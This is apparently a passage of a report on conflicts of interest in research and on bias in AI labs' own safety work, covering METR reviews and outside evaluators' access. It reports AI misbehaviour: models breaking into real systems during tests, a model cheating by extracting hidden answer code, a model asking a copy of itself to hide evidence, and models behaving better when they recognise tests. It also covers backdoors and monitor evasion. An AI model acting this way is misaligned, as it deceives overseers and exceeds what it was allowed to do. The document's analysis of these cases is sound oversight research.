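An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat came much closer to isolating the effect of the payment system. Plants there with high pollution potential must submit a yearly environmental audit. Normally the plant chooses the audit firm and pays it, so an auditor with a reputation for leniency wins more business. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to change this for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, over two years. The other plants kept the old system. The new one worked as follows:

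1. The research team assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool of money paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), whatever the report said. Plants in the old system paid about 24,000 on average, which was usually less than it cost to take all the measurements.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges rechecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places.
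4. In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the team had the colleges take readings at plants in the old system to check how honest ordinary audits were. Auditors had reported 7% of readings for suspended particulates, an air pollutant, as above the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, where they would show compliance without looking too good. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

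The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, almost entirely because the dirtiest plants cleaned up. Those plants had the most to fear from accurate reports because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, mainly for extreme violations.

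This is strong evidence that institutions can change what people with conflicts of interest report without replacing them. It is weaker evidence that changing the payer is enough, because the experiment changed four things at once and Duflo and colleagues could not separate their effects. They thought the changes depended on one another. Without rechecks, for instance, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor. Reported pollution also jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses had an effect of their own.

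The auditors in Gujarat also seem to have known that their reports were false. When an audit costs less than the measurements it requires, somebody is probably inventing numbers. This is very different from "moral seduction", the gradual and unconscious drift that Moore and colleagues described. Bonuses for accuracy may work better on people who know that they are lying than on people who sincerely believe a biased conclusion.

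### Declaring the conflict

Reforms like Gujarat's are very rare. Duflo and colleagues knew of no market in which someone other than the audited party hires the auditor. The usual remedy, which is much easier to carry out, is for the person with the conflict to declare it and for the audience to take it into account.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested whether audiences adjust. They assigned 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University to be estimators or advisers. Estimators guessed the value of jars of coins and earned more for accurate guesses, but saw each jar for only about ten seconds from about three feet away. Advisers examined the jars closely and gave the estimators a written suggestion. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate. Others earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and in half of that group a note in large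 bold type told the estimator so. The figures below come from Cain's dissertation, which reports the experiment in full. The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

| What the adviser was paid for | Did the estimator know? | Average advice | Advice above the adviser's own private estimate | Estimator's average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | Yes | $16.48 | $0.82 | $5.25 |
| A high guess | No | $20.16 | $3.32 | $5.14 |
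| A high guess | Yes | $24.16 | $7.10 | $6.69 |

Disclosure more than doubled the exaggeration. Cain and colleagues wrote that advisers may exaggerate more because they expect listeners to discount their advice, and may feel less guilty about it because listeners have been warned. Estimators who were told about the conflict did discount the advice somewhat more, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so their estimates were less accurate than those of estimators who weren't told.

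The jars were a flawed test because people tended to underestimate what they held, so moderately inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth than honest advice. This is why the estimators in the second row did no worse than those in the first. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, avoided the problem by asking people to estimate the number of filled dots in a grid and telling the advisers the right answer. Disclosure again made the advice more biased. Advisers overstated the number by 29 dots on average when their conflict was hidden, and by 92 when it was disclosed.

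Sah and Loewenstein then let advisers choose between conflicted pay and pay for accuracy, and this time disclosure improved the advice. When the choice would stay secret, 63% took the conflicted pay, compared with 33% when they would have to disclose it. The average overstatement fell from 62 dots to 8. Disclosure therefore seems to help when advisers can avoid the conflict and to do harm when they can't. Lab researchers can avoid some conflicts but not others. Equity is optional, at least in principle, so a rule that safety staff must publish their holdings might lead some of them to decline the shares, but they would still be the lab's employees.

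Experiments in which people guess at coins and dots for a few dollars are a poor model of scientists with reputations to protect. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) accept that laboratory experiments disagree about disclosure, and that feedback, sanctions and professional norms may soften its bad effects. But they argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. It is harder for a reader to adjust for a sincere expert's shares in a lab, because the reader has to guess the size of a bias that the expert may not have noticed.

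### Social media research

Readers can't adjust for a conflict of interest that researchers don't disclose. For *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) collected 295 papers about social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched public records for ties between the papers' 1,210 authors and Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. They counted funding from one of these companies, employment there or collaboration with its staff as a tie if it fell within the three to five years covered by the journal's disclosure rules.

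About half of the papers (49%) had at least one such tie, but a reader could have discovered one from the paper itself in only 20% of cases. Among the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie. Editors with ties handled about a third of the papers that had academic editors, and about 30% of the reviewers whom the journals named also had ties. Assuming that anonymous reviewers resemble the named ones, Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimated that at most a fifth of this literature was free of industry ties from writing through review.

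These figures sound worse than they are in one respect, because a paper counts if even one author has a tie, and only 21% of authors had one. Co-writing a paper with a Microsoft employee counts as a tie even if the later paper is about Facebook. In another respect the figures are probably too low, because only 14% of the years of company funding the team found in editors' CVs appeared in public records. Two of the team's own members belong to a university centre that has received money from Microsoft.

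The study found that ties to the companies were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation, which directs attention to users, and unusually rare in research on how platforms behave. The companies might have steered researchers towards the first topic, or they might have funded people who already preferred it. The study did not test whether authors with ties reached more favourable conclusions about the companies.

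The second possibility is called industrial selection. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) consider it a danger for research on AI as well as social media. A company funds honest scientists whose interests and methods happen to suit it, and doesn't interfere with their work. Their careers prosper, they become editors and reviewers, and the field shifts in the company's favor although nobody has changed a result. Asking each scientist whether the money affected their work would not reveal the problem, because each could truthfully answer no.

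### "Independence by permission"

The outside academics who worked on Meta's 2020 US election project took no money from the company, but they still depended on it. Meta covered the cost of the research, while the academics controlled the design of the studies and had the final say on how to interpret the results. In *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), Meta credited them with "full operational and intellectual independence".

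Michael Wagner, a professor of journalism, watched the project for about three years as its official observer and sat through more than 500 hours of meetings. His 2023 article in *Science* judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy. He nevertheless called the arrangement "independence by permission" and advised against using it as a model. In an interview with Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, he described what Meta still controlled:

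- Meta kept the raw data on individual users. The academics could check code and watch Meta's staff run analyses on a shared screen, but could not work with the data on their own computers.
- Meta could refuse a request on privacy or legal grounds. It also declined to let the academics invent and test new features for the platform.
- Meta's staff knew what data existed, and the academics had to know what to ask for. One academic regretted, after *Science* had accepted a paper, that the team had not had data on who was connected to whom. A Meta researcher replied that network data would have been possible. The academic had understood the earlier answer to be no.

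Wagner could not tell whether that last case was evasion or a misunderstanding. Former Meta employees had told him that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information. But he thought Meta's staff were eager to help with questions of method.

Wagner was similarly careful about the order in which the papers appeared. Most of the first four reported experiments, such as switching people to a chronological feed, and many headline writers took the results to mean that Facebook was not to blame for polarisation. In the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?*, he said that Meta's researchers had expected these experiments to show no big effects and had pushed to finish them first. But experiments are also quicker to analyse and easier to publish in a leading journal, so a team with no interest in protecting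 Meta might well have chosen the same order.

The academics had guarded against the funding effect about as well as anyone could, and Wagner trusted what they published. But there were still questions they could not study, or did not know they could study, and readers could not have discovered this from the finished papers.

### How well the comparison fits AI safety

Frontier labs resemble these companies in the ways that seem to matter most. They pay for research on their own products, decide what to publish and hold the data that outside researchers would need. The analogy is weaker in three other respects.

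Drug trials follow set protocols with agreed outcomes, such as deaths or blood pressure, so Lundh and colleagues could count favourable results. AI safety has few agreed measures. Two teams can test the same model for deception in different ways and disagree about what the scores mean, so the figure of 1.27 can't be applied to AI labs. Bias is no less likely there, though, because the lack of standards gives researchers more choices to make, and each choice is an opportunity for bias.

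In Gujarat, an engineering college could check an auditor's reading by measuring the same chimney again. Outsiders with access to a model can repeat some safety tests in much the same way. But no measurement can check a judgement that a lab's safeguards are good enough to prevent a catastrophe, so there would be no basis for paying an accuracy bonus for it.

The most important difference is which results benefit the company. A drug company profits when a late trial finds that its product works. Much safety research looks for faults, and a lab can benefit from finding them because it can fix them before customers or attackers discover them. Medicine has a rough parallel at an earlier stage. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* pooled animal experiments on statins, a class of heart drugs, and found that the company-funded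 ones reported smaller benefits. One plausible reason is that a company deciding whether to pay for expensive human trials would lose money if it overestimated a drug's benefits. Even so, 18 of 19 company-funded studies drew conclusions that favoured the drug, compared with 21 of 28 others, although this difference could be due to chance.

So the direction of any bias in a lab should depend on whether the lab can fix what its researchers find. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues make a similar point about asbestos and oil companies, which learned early about harms they could not remedy without losing their profits, and chose not to disclose them. If a safety researcher discovers that a model leaks passwords, the lab will want to know and can probably fix it. A conclusion that nobody can make the next model safe, or that governments should stop the lab from training it, is much more like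 the link between asbestos and lung disease. The record of other industries gives good reason to want outsiders to check conclusions like these, but little reason to distrust a lab's researchers on problems the lab can fix.

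## Is there evidence of bias in the labs' own safety research?

Nobody has measured a funding effect in AI safety research as Lundh and colleagues did for drug trials. The evidence on AI labs is patchier. Two research teams have counted how often labs publish on different topics, journalists and former employees have described what labs hold back, and METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports in detail. These kinds of evidence should be considered separately, because a lab could publish only accurate papers and still mislead the public by what it leaves out.

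### What the labs study

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written by researchers at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. They used an OpenAI model to help identify 1,178 papers on safety or reliability. These made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities', so the companies did not publish proportionally less about safety.

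Company papers concentrated on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release, while universities did most of the work on ethics and bias. Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words related to high-risk uses and faults of models already on the market, and found them in 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. They called this severe neglect by the companies and blamed commercial incentives and a preoccupation with existential risk.

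The gap of two percentage points is small and varies a lot by topic. The counts below credit each institution in proportion to its share of a paper's authors. The percentages are shares of all 3,578 university papers and 1,527 company papers, counted the same way.

| Topic | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) |
| Medicine | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) |
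| Finance | 36 (1.0%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) |
| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) |

Companies devote about twice as large a share of their papers to accuracy as universities do, but only about a third as large a share to misinformation. Inaccuracy annoys customers, so a lab profits from fixing it, while misinformation mostly harms other people. This is roughly the pattern that the experience of other industries would predict. But persuasion and flattery are also embarrassing subjects for a lab, and the shares there are nearly equal. The gap in medicine has an innocent explanation, since several of these universities run hospitals. Most topics have only six to nine company papers, so a few more would change these comparisons.

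The study also provides little evidence about the judgements at the centre of this dispute, because a search for words like "phishing" and "hiring" cannot show whether labs avoid asking if anyone should train the next model.

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) scored 186 reports that developers published with their new models and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders, on seven social topics such as bias, privacy and environmental impact. A score of 0 meant no evaluation on the topic, 1 a vague mention, 2 a concrete result with little about the method, and 3 enough detail to make sense of the result. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64.

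This gap is much less damning than it looks. The team found outside evaluations mainly by searching for work on each topic, so a paper on bias was included because it evaluated bias, and it naturally scored well on that topic. A developer's report was included because a model had come out, and it scored 0 on every topic it skipped. The scores also measure detail rather than soundness. And the team left out the evaluations that METR and the UK government's AI institute conduct with labs, because those cover other subjects, such as biological weapons.

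The trend within single companies is better evidence. Reuel and colleagues found that reporting on bias and environmental cost became less common and less detailed over successive models. Meta published detailed bias results for its early language models but mentioned bias only vaguely for its latest. Difficulty can't be the whole explanation if the same company reported such results before. The team also interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. One said of environmental costs that "companies don't want to make themselves look bad", and another said that bias was "something we downplay" in the current political climate.

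However, nonprofit developers scored no better than companies in the reports that accompanied new models. Both averaged 0.56, while universities that built models averaged 0.77 and government bodies only 0.36. If profit were the main reason for thin reporting, nonprofits should have scored clearly higher than companies, though one interviewee suggested that nonprofits evaluate less because they have less money. Developers of every kind may dislike describing the faults of their own models.

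### What the labs hold back

When a release report omits energy use, a reader can't tell whether the lab never measured it or measured it and withheld the figure. The best-known allegation that a lab held back unwelcome research concerns OpenAI's economists. In December 2025, WIRED cited four unnamed people in reporting that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing work on the harm AI could do to the economy. Tom Cunningham, an economist on the team, had left in September and gone to METR. According to WIRED's sources, he had concluded that it had become hard to publish high-quality research at OpenAI, and he wrote in a parting message that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as an advocate for the company.

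OpenAI's spokesman replied that the economists did rigorous work, including on where AI might cause disruption, and that the company had widened the team's scope since hiring its first chief economist in 2024. WIRED also described a message that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, sent to staff after Cunningham left. Kwon did not want OpenAI to avoid hard subjects, but he argued that a company that releases AI should build solutions as well as point out problems.

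Kwon's view is reasonable for a company, but it could still bias what the company publishes. If findings are easier to publish with a remedy, those without one are more likely to go unpublished. WIRED's account falls well short of proving that this happened, because it depends largely on anonymous sources and outsiders have no list of unpublished papers to compare with the published ones. The account also concerns forecasts about jobs, which differ from tests of dangerous models.

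The dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 was closer to safety work. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) recounts that the *Wall Street Journal* first reported on 1 October that the company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. The researchers denied mishandling information in an open letter on 8 October, and OpenAI publicly defended the firings the next day.

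Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reported both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but it gave no details. Korbak wrote that OpenAI said it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI itself had brought in METR to investigate how OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that advanced AI can still be monitored. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from what he shared. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

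Both accounts could be true, since a researcher can break a confidentiality rule while doing valuable safety work. Outsiders can't judge without seeing the messages and the policy. The firings don't show that OpenAI suppressed a particular finding, and METR had already published a detailed report on the Hugging Face incident in late August.

The effect on the remaining staff depends much less on who is right. Employees who don't know exactly which messages led to three colleagues losing their jobs will probably tell METR less than the rules allow. The three wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. If they are right, outside reviews of OpenAI could get worse without any change in its written policy, and readers of those reviews couldn't tell.

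### Whether the conclusions survive an outside check

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are probably the fullest published checks of a lab's safety conclusions. METR saw private evidence for most of the reviews, on terms Anthropic had agreed to. Four of them cover sabotage, in which a model acts on its own in ways that help cause a catastrophe, and automated research, in which AI does so much scientific work, especially on AI itself, that progress becomes dangerously fast.

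| Anthropic's report | Danger | Anthropic's rating | METR on the rating | METR on the argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Sabotage | Very low | Agreed | Mostly clear, with some overconfidence |
| February 2026, on Claude Opus 4.6 | Sabotage | Very low | Agreed | Several weak steps |
| February 2026 | Automated research | Very low | Agreed, relying on outside evidence | Inadequate |
| August 2026 | Automated research | Low | Agreed | Anthropic may already have crossed a warning threshold |

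Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report as practice for possible future obligations, and Anthropic published it with an internal critique and one from METR. METR disagreed with the report mainly over whether the model could pursue bad aims without spelling them out in its written reasoning (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones, and METR noted that Anthropic's published report had dealt with many of the earlier issues.

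METR again agreed that the risk was very low, though not negligible, when it reviewed the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. But METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment tests had missed, and it suspected that the model might behave better when it recognised a test. METR was more confident in its verdict because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

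METR was much more critical of the February 2026 section on automated research. Opus 4.6 had outgrown most of Anthropic's tests of how well a model works on its own, meaning that it scored too close to the top for the tests to be informative. So Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. In METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the reviewers found these faults, among others:

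- The most reassuring answer on offer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who thought the chance was 45% would have ticked the same box as someone who thought it was zero.
- Five people at first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, and did not do the same with the people whose answers were reassuring.
- The survey's opening told staff that Anthropic would use it to rule a higher danger level in or out, and the table with the crucial question referred to abilities "we don't expect to see".
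- The argument considered only full automation. If AI carried out all the experiments while people still chose the direction, progress could already become dangerously fast.

METR's original review also questioned the honesty of Anthropic's presentation. Anthropic had written that none of the five participants believed the model met the threshold, but one never answered the question directly, even after the follow-up. METR described this as counting a missing answer as a no. Anthropic was expected to correct the sentence, so METR dropped the complaint from its updated review, along with a minor one about the missing word "modest", and had no remaining objection to how Anthropic presented its evidence. The main verdict in both versions was that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR accepted the conclusion only because of its own tests and because months of public use had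 produced no credible report of the model automating a risky field.

Most of these faults made the model look safer, as we would expect if the people running the survey were biased. But METR was checking whether a reassuring argument was too weak, so it was more likely to notice mistakes in that direction. It also had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five staff members hard. A hurried team with no stake in the result could have written a similar survey.

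METR's agreement with all four ratings is also weaker evidence of impartiality than it seems, because a biased assessor and an unbiased one will both call the risk low when a catastrophe is unlikely. Their ratings would differ only for a model whose danger was in real doubt.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The August 2026 report came closer to such a case. Anthropic's policy sets a warning threshold for the speed of AI progress. Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic meets this threshold when its models improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause of the change. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but they thought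 it plausible that the company had crossed its threshold by then.

METR had read both the public and private versions of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared their wording. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate of just under 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, and then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

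Nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. Suppose, for illustration, that the estimate is 1.97 with a standard error of 0.2 and that errors in either direction are equally likely. The chance that the true figure exceeds 2 is then about 44%. Anthropic believed its estimate was too high, which would lower that chance somewhat, but a reader of the public sentence might well have guessed 10%.

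Anthropic's public wording was accurate as a best guess, and its public report did carry a warning. SiliconANGLE quoted the company as being "less confident in this assessment" than before. Anthropic was therefore not concealing a known breach, but it privately thought that it might have passed the threshold, and its public wording made this seem less likely. This resembles the drug trials whose conclusions were more favorable than their results. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar complaint in *Anthropic Risk Report*, writing that Anthropic concedes versions of his objections at several points without changing its conclusions.

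Cotra reported that by early November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The statement may reflect three more months of progress, the legal danger of understating a risk to investors, or both. Cotra thought Anthropic had already met the threshold. She works at METR but took no part in its investigation inside Anthropic, which is described in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

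### Disclosures that cost the labs something

Labs have also published information that a company intent on protecting its image would have withheld. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic could have blamed only the mistake, but in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) it judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment by the models in those four cases.

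Anthropic's August risk report was also less reassuring than the one before. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic also revealed an internal model, apparently stronger than its best public one, that it did not plan to release. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company also admitted that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters that screen for dangerous uses, and it now rated the earlier risk from known chemical and biological weapons as higher.

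In September 2026 Reuters, relaying the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The *Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

These cases are strong evidence against the view that a lab's safety staff produce only reassurance, but some were more voluntary than others. One of Anthropic's models had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where any outsider might have found it, so staying silent would have been risky. Outsiders were far less likely to discover the gap in the filters, so that admission is more impressive. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so it lost weeks rather than a whole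 generation of products.

Most of these faults are also ones a lab can fix, and other industries give the least reason to expect companies to conceal faults of that kind. A harder case is the call by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for the whole industry to slow down, which Brinsa dates to September. Few companies ask for limits on their own product, but an industry-wide slowdown would put a leading lab at much less of a disadvantage than stopping alone. Axios had also reported in August that Anthropic was not slowing its development broadly.

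### Why nobody can yet single out employment

None of this evidence isolates employment as the cause of any difference between lab researchers and outsiders, and there seems to be no published study that does. People inside labs have seen more evidence, chose to work there, usually study different subjects and publish only what their employer approves. Each of these could produce a difference even if pay and loyalty distorted nobody's judgement. METR, for example, may have judged Anthropic's survey harshly because its staff are more impartial, or because they had learned from their own experiments on how AI affects programmers' productivity how badly people estimate such effects. People who distrust labs may also be more likely to join METR.

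A convincing study would have to hold the evidence constant and vary only the assessor's connection to the company. It could work like this:

1. Researchers collect the evidence files behind a large number of real release decisions and remove the companies' names.
2. Lab staff and outsiders with similar experience read the same files. Working alone, they estimate the chance of events that will be settled within months, such as someone defeating the model's safeguards.
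3. The researchers tell a random half of the lab staff that a file comes from their own employer, and the other half that it comes from a rival.
4. They score everyone's estimates against what happened.

The third step matters most because both halves of the lab staff have read the same file and chose the same employer, so a consistent gap between their judgments would have to come from whose model they think they are judging. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman assigned affiliations at random in much the same way, but their participants had no career at stake. Staff might recognise their own lab's model, which would spoil the comparison, so the files would need careful editing.

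Detecting bias this way would also take many judgements. Suppose outsiders called 50% of the models safe and insiders 64%, matching the gap between independent and company drug trials. A simple comparison would need about 190 statistically independent judgements from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. METR has done far too few reviews of Anthropic for that.

Researchers could run a cheaper study by recording forecasts from lab staff every few months and checking whether those who leave become more worried than those who stay. But many people leave because their views are already changing. Staff who lose their jobs when a company closes a whole team would make a better comparison because they did not choose when to leave, but they may resent the company, and they also lose access to its evidence when they leave.

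Neither design can score judgements about catastrophe, because nobody can wait for the outcome. Bias on questions that resolve within months would be reason to suspect bias on questions about catastrophe, but a good score on the short-term questions would be only modestly reassuring. The experiment with evidence files also depends on labs handing them over, and the labs most willing to do so may be the ones with the least to hide.

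## What can outside researchers not do without a lab's access?

According to the access argument, even an impartial outsider will make mistakes without a lab's evidence. How serious those mistakes are depends on the question. Anyone with an account can check whether a chatbot will help write a scam email, but an outsider needs a lab's cooperation to check whether its unreleased models have tried to switch off their own monitoring. The table lists the kinds of access, roughly from most public to most private, with a safety question that each one lets researchers study.

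| Access to | A question an outsider can then answer |
|---|---|
| A public interface | Can a user get the released product to do something harmful? |
| A model with its safeguards removed | What could the model do for someone who got past the safeguards? |
| Raw reasoning text | Did the model fail a dangerous task because it couldn't do it, or because it had noticed the test? |
| Weights and internal activity | Does the model have a harmful behaviour that no ordinary prompt sets off? |
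| Training data and intermediate versions | What in training produced a behaviour, and when did it appear? |
| Unreleased models | Is a model dangerous before the public can use it? |
| Incident logs, plans and staff | Has a model already misbehaved inside the lab, and what did the lab do about it? |

This order is only approximate. Evaluators have often tested a model shortly before its release without seeing its weights, and anyone can download the weights of an open model.

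### What each kind of access adds

In early 2024, outsiders who tested the best models could usually do little more than type prompts and read the answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) called this black-box access. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word. White-box access covers the whole model, including its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its activations (the values it computes while handling a prompt). Outside-the-box access means information about how the lab built, tested and uses the model.

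Black-box tests can find failures but can't rule them out. Suppose an auditor sends 10,000 prompts and the model behaves well every time. The auditor can then be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000 (the standard rule is three divided by the number of trials). At that rate, a product that answers a billion prompts a day could still fail up to 300,000 times. The estimate also assumes that the test prompts resemble real ones. A backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular phrase sets off, breaks that assumption. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^24 six-word phrases, so random sampling has almost no chance of finding the right one.

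*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to black-box testing. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, and points out that black-box tests work on any system and show how it would behave in practice. This is a good argument for using such tests on released products, because their behaviour is what harms people, but a weaker one for using them on models that a lab plans to change, combine with new tools or use internally.

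When a public model refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen, it may be unable to explain, or it may be able to but trained to refuse. Testers can find out which by using a "helpful-only" version, which the lab hasn't trained to refuse, with the filters around the model switched off. This gives them a better estimate of what someone could get from the model by stealing it or getting around its safeguards.

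Raw reasoning text helps with a similar ambiguity. Many models write out their working before they answer, and labs generally show the public only a summary of it. METR (2026) received the full text when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, along with a version of the model without safeguards. METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that it completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. When METR counted cheating as failure, the time horizon was 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. When it counted cheating as success, the time horizon was over 270 hours, far beyond what the tests can reliably measure.

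METR didn't regard either number as robust. It based its conclusion that the model was not far ahead of its rivals partly on the long-term trend and partly on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared. So even an evaluator with unusually good access to the model had to rely on the lab's own measurements.

A model's stated reasons also don't always match what produced its answer, which is one argument for looking directly at its internal activity, or activations. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. With prompts alone, the auditor can only look for pandering in the model's answers, but access to the activations also lets them train a classifier to guess whether the user claimed to be liberal or conservative. If no classifier can do it, the model probably isn't tailoring its answers to that fact. White-box access also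 lets auditors calculate which changes to a prompt would push the model hardest towards a harmful answer, and retrain the model to see whether a dormant ability returns.

These methods are imperfect and can't yet explain a whole model, as Casper and colleagues acknowledged. But they are needed more as models learn to recognise tests. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, argued in 2026 that a model able to deceive and to detect a test could look harmless to evaluators and act differently in use.

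Outsiders can find weaknesses in a closed model without access to its weights, because attacks on open models often transfer to closed ones. Casper and colleagues report that researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing them on open models and then trying them on the closed ones. But outsiders can't use this method to conclude that a closed model has no weaknesses.

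Training data and intermediate versions of a model help researchers find the causes of its behavior. A high test score, for example, means little if the questions were in the training data. Because some widely used datasets were public, researchers were able to find hateful and sexually abusive material in them. Some nonprofit developers, such as the Allen Institute for AI, publish both their data and intermediate versions, but frontier labs keep them private.

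Without a lab's access, outside researchers cannot test unreleased models, and some dangers arise before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model in internal use might also try to corrupt the training of its successor. Outside researchers would not see this, and finding no problems in the public version would not rule it out.

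The GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation also shows what incident logs can add. OpenAI told METR of cases in which the model had tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught this, because it would probably have caught worse tendencies too. But METR warned that a cleaner record in a later model could mean either that the model behaved better or that it was better at evading the monitors. METR thought evaluators could not tell which by testing a model before release, because they would need deep access to the lab's internal systems.

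Staff can tell outside researchers things that no log records. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, argued in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that interviews with employees help outside researchers find their own blind spots. The academics who worked with Meta had such a blind spot when they didn't ask for network data they might have been able to get.

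### How far access has widened

The team that became METR had early access to several versions of GPT-4 before its release in 2023. It couldn't retrain them and never received the final version, which was more capable in some relevant ways. METR later wrote that nobody should describe it as having audited GPT-4 or Claude. The team worked under confidentiality agreements, and neither lab had formally committed to letting the results affect its release decisions. Access had improved a great deal by June 2026, at least for METR, which was getting raw reasoning, reports of internal incidents and a model version without safeguards from OpenAI.

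According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), most outside evaluators still had the same access as ordinary users as of December 2025. Government institutes had tried deeper access in a small but growing number of collaborations, but grey-box and white-box access remained very limited. Few assessments looked at how a company makes decisions or at the safeguards around its models.

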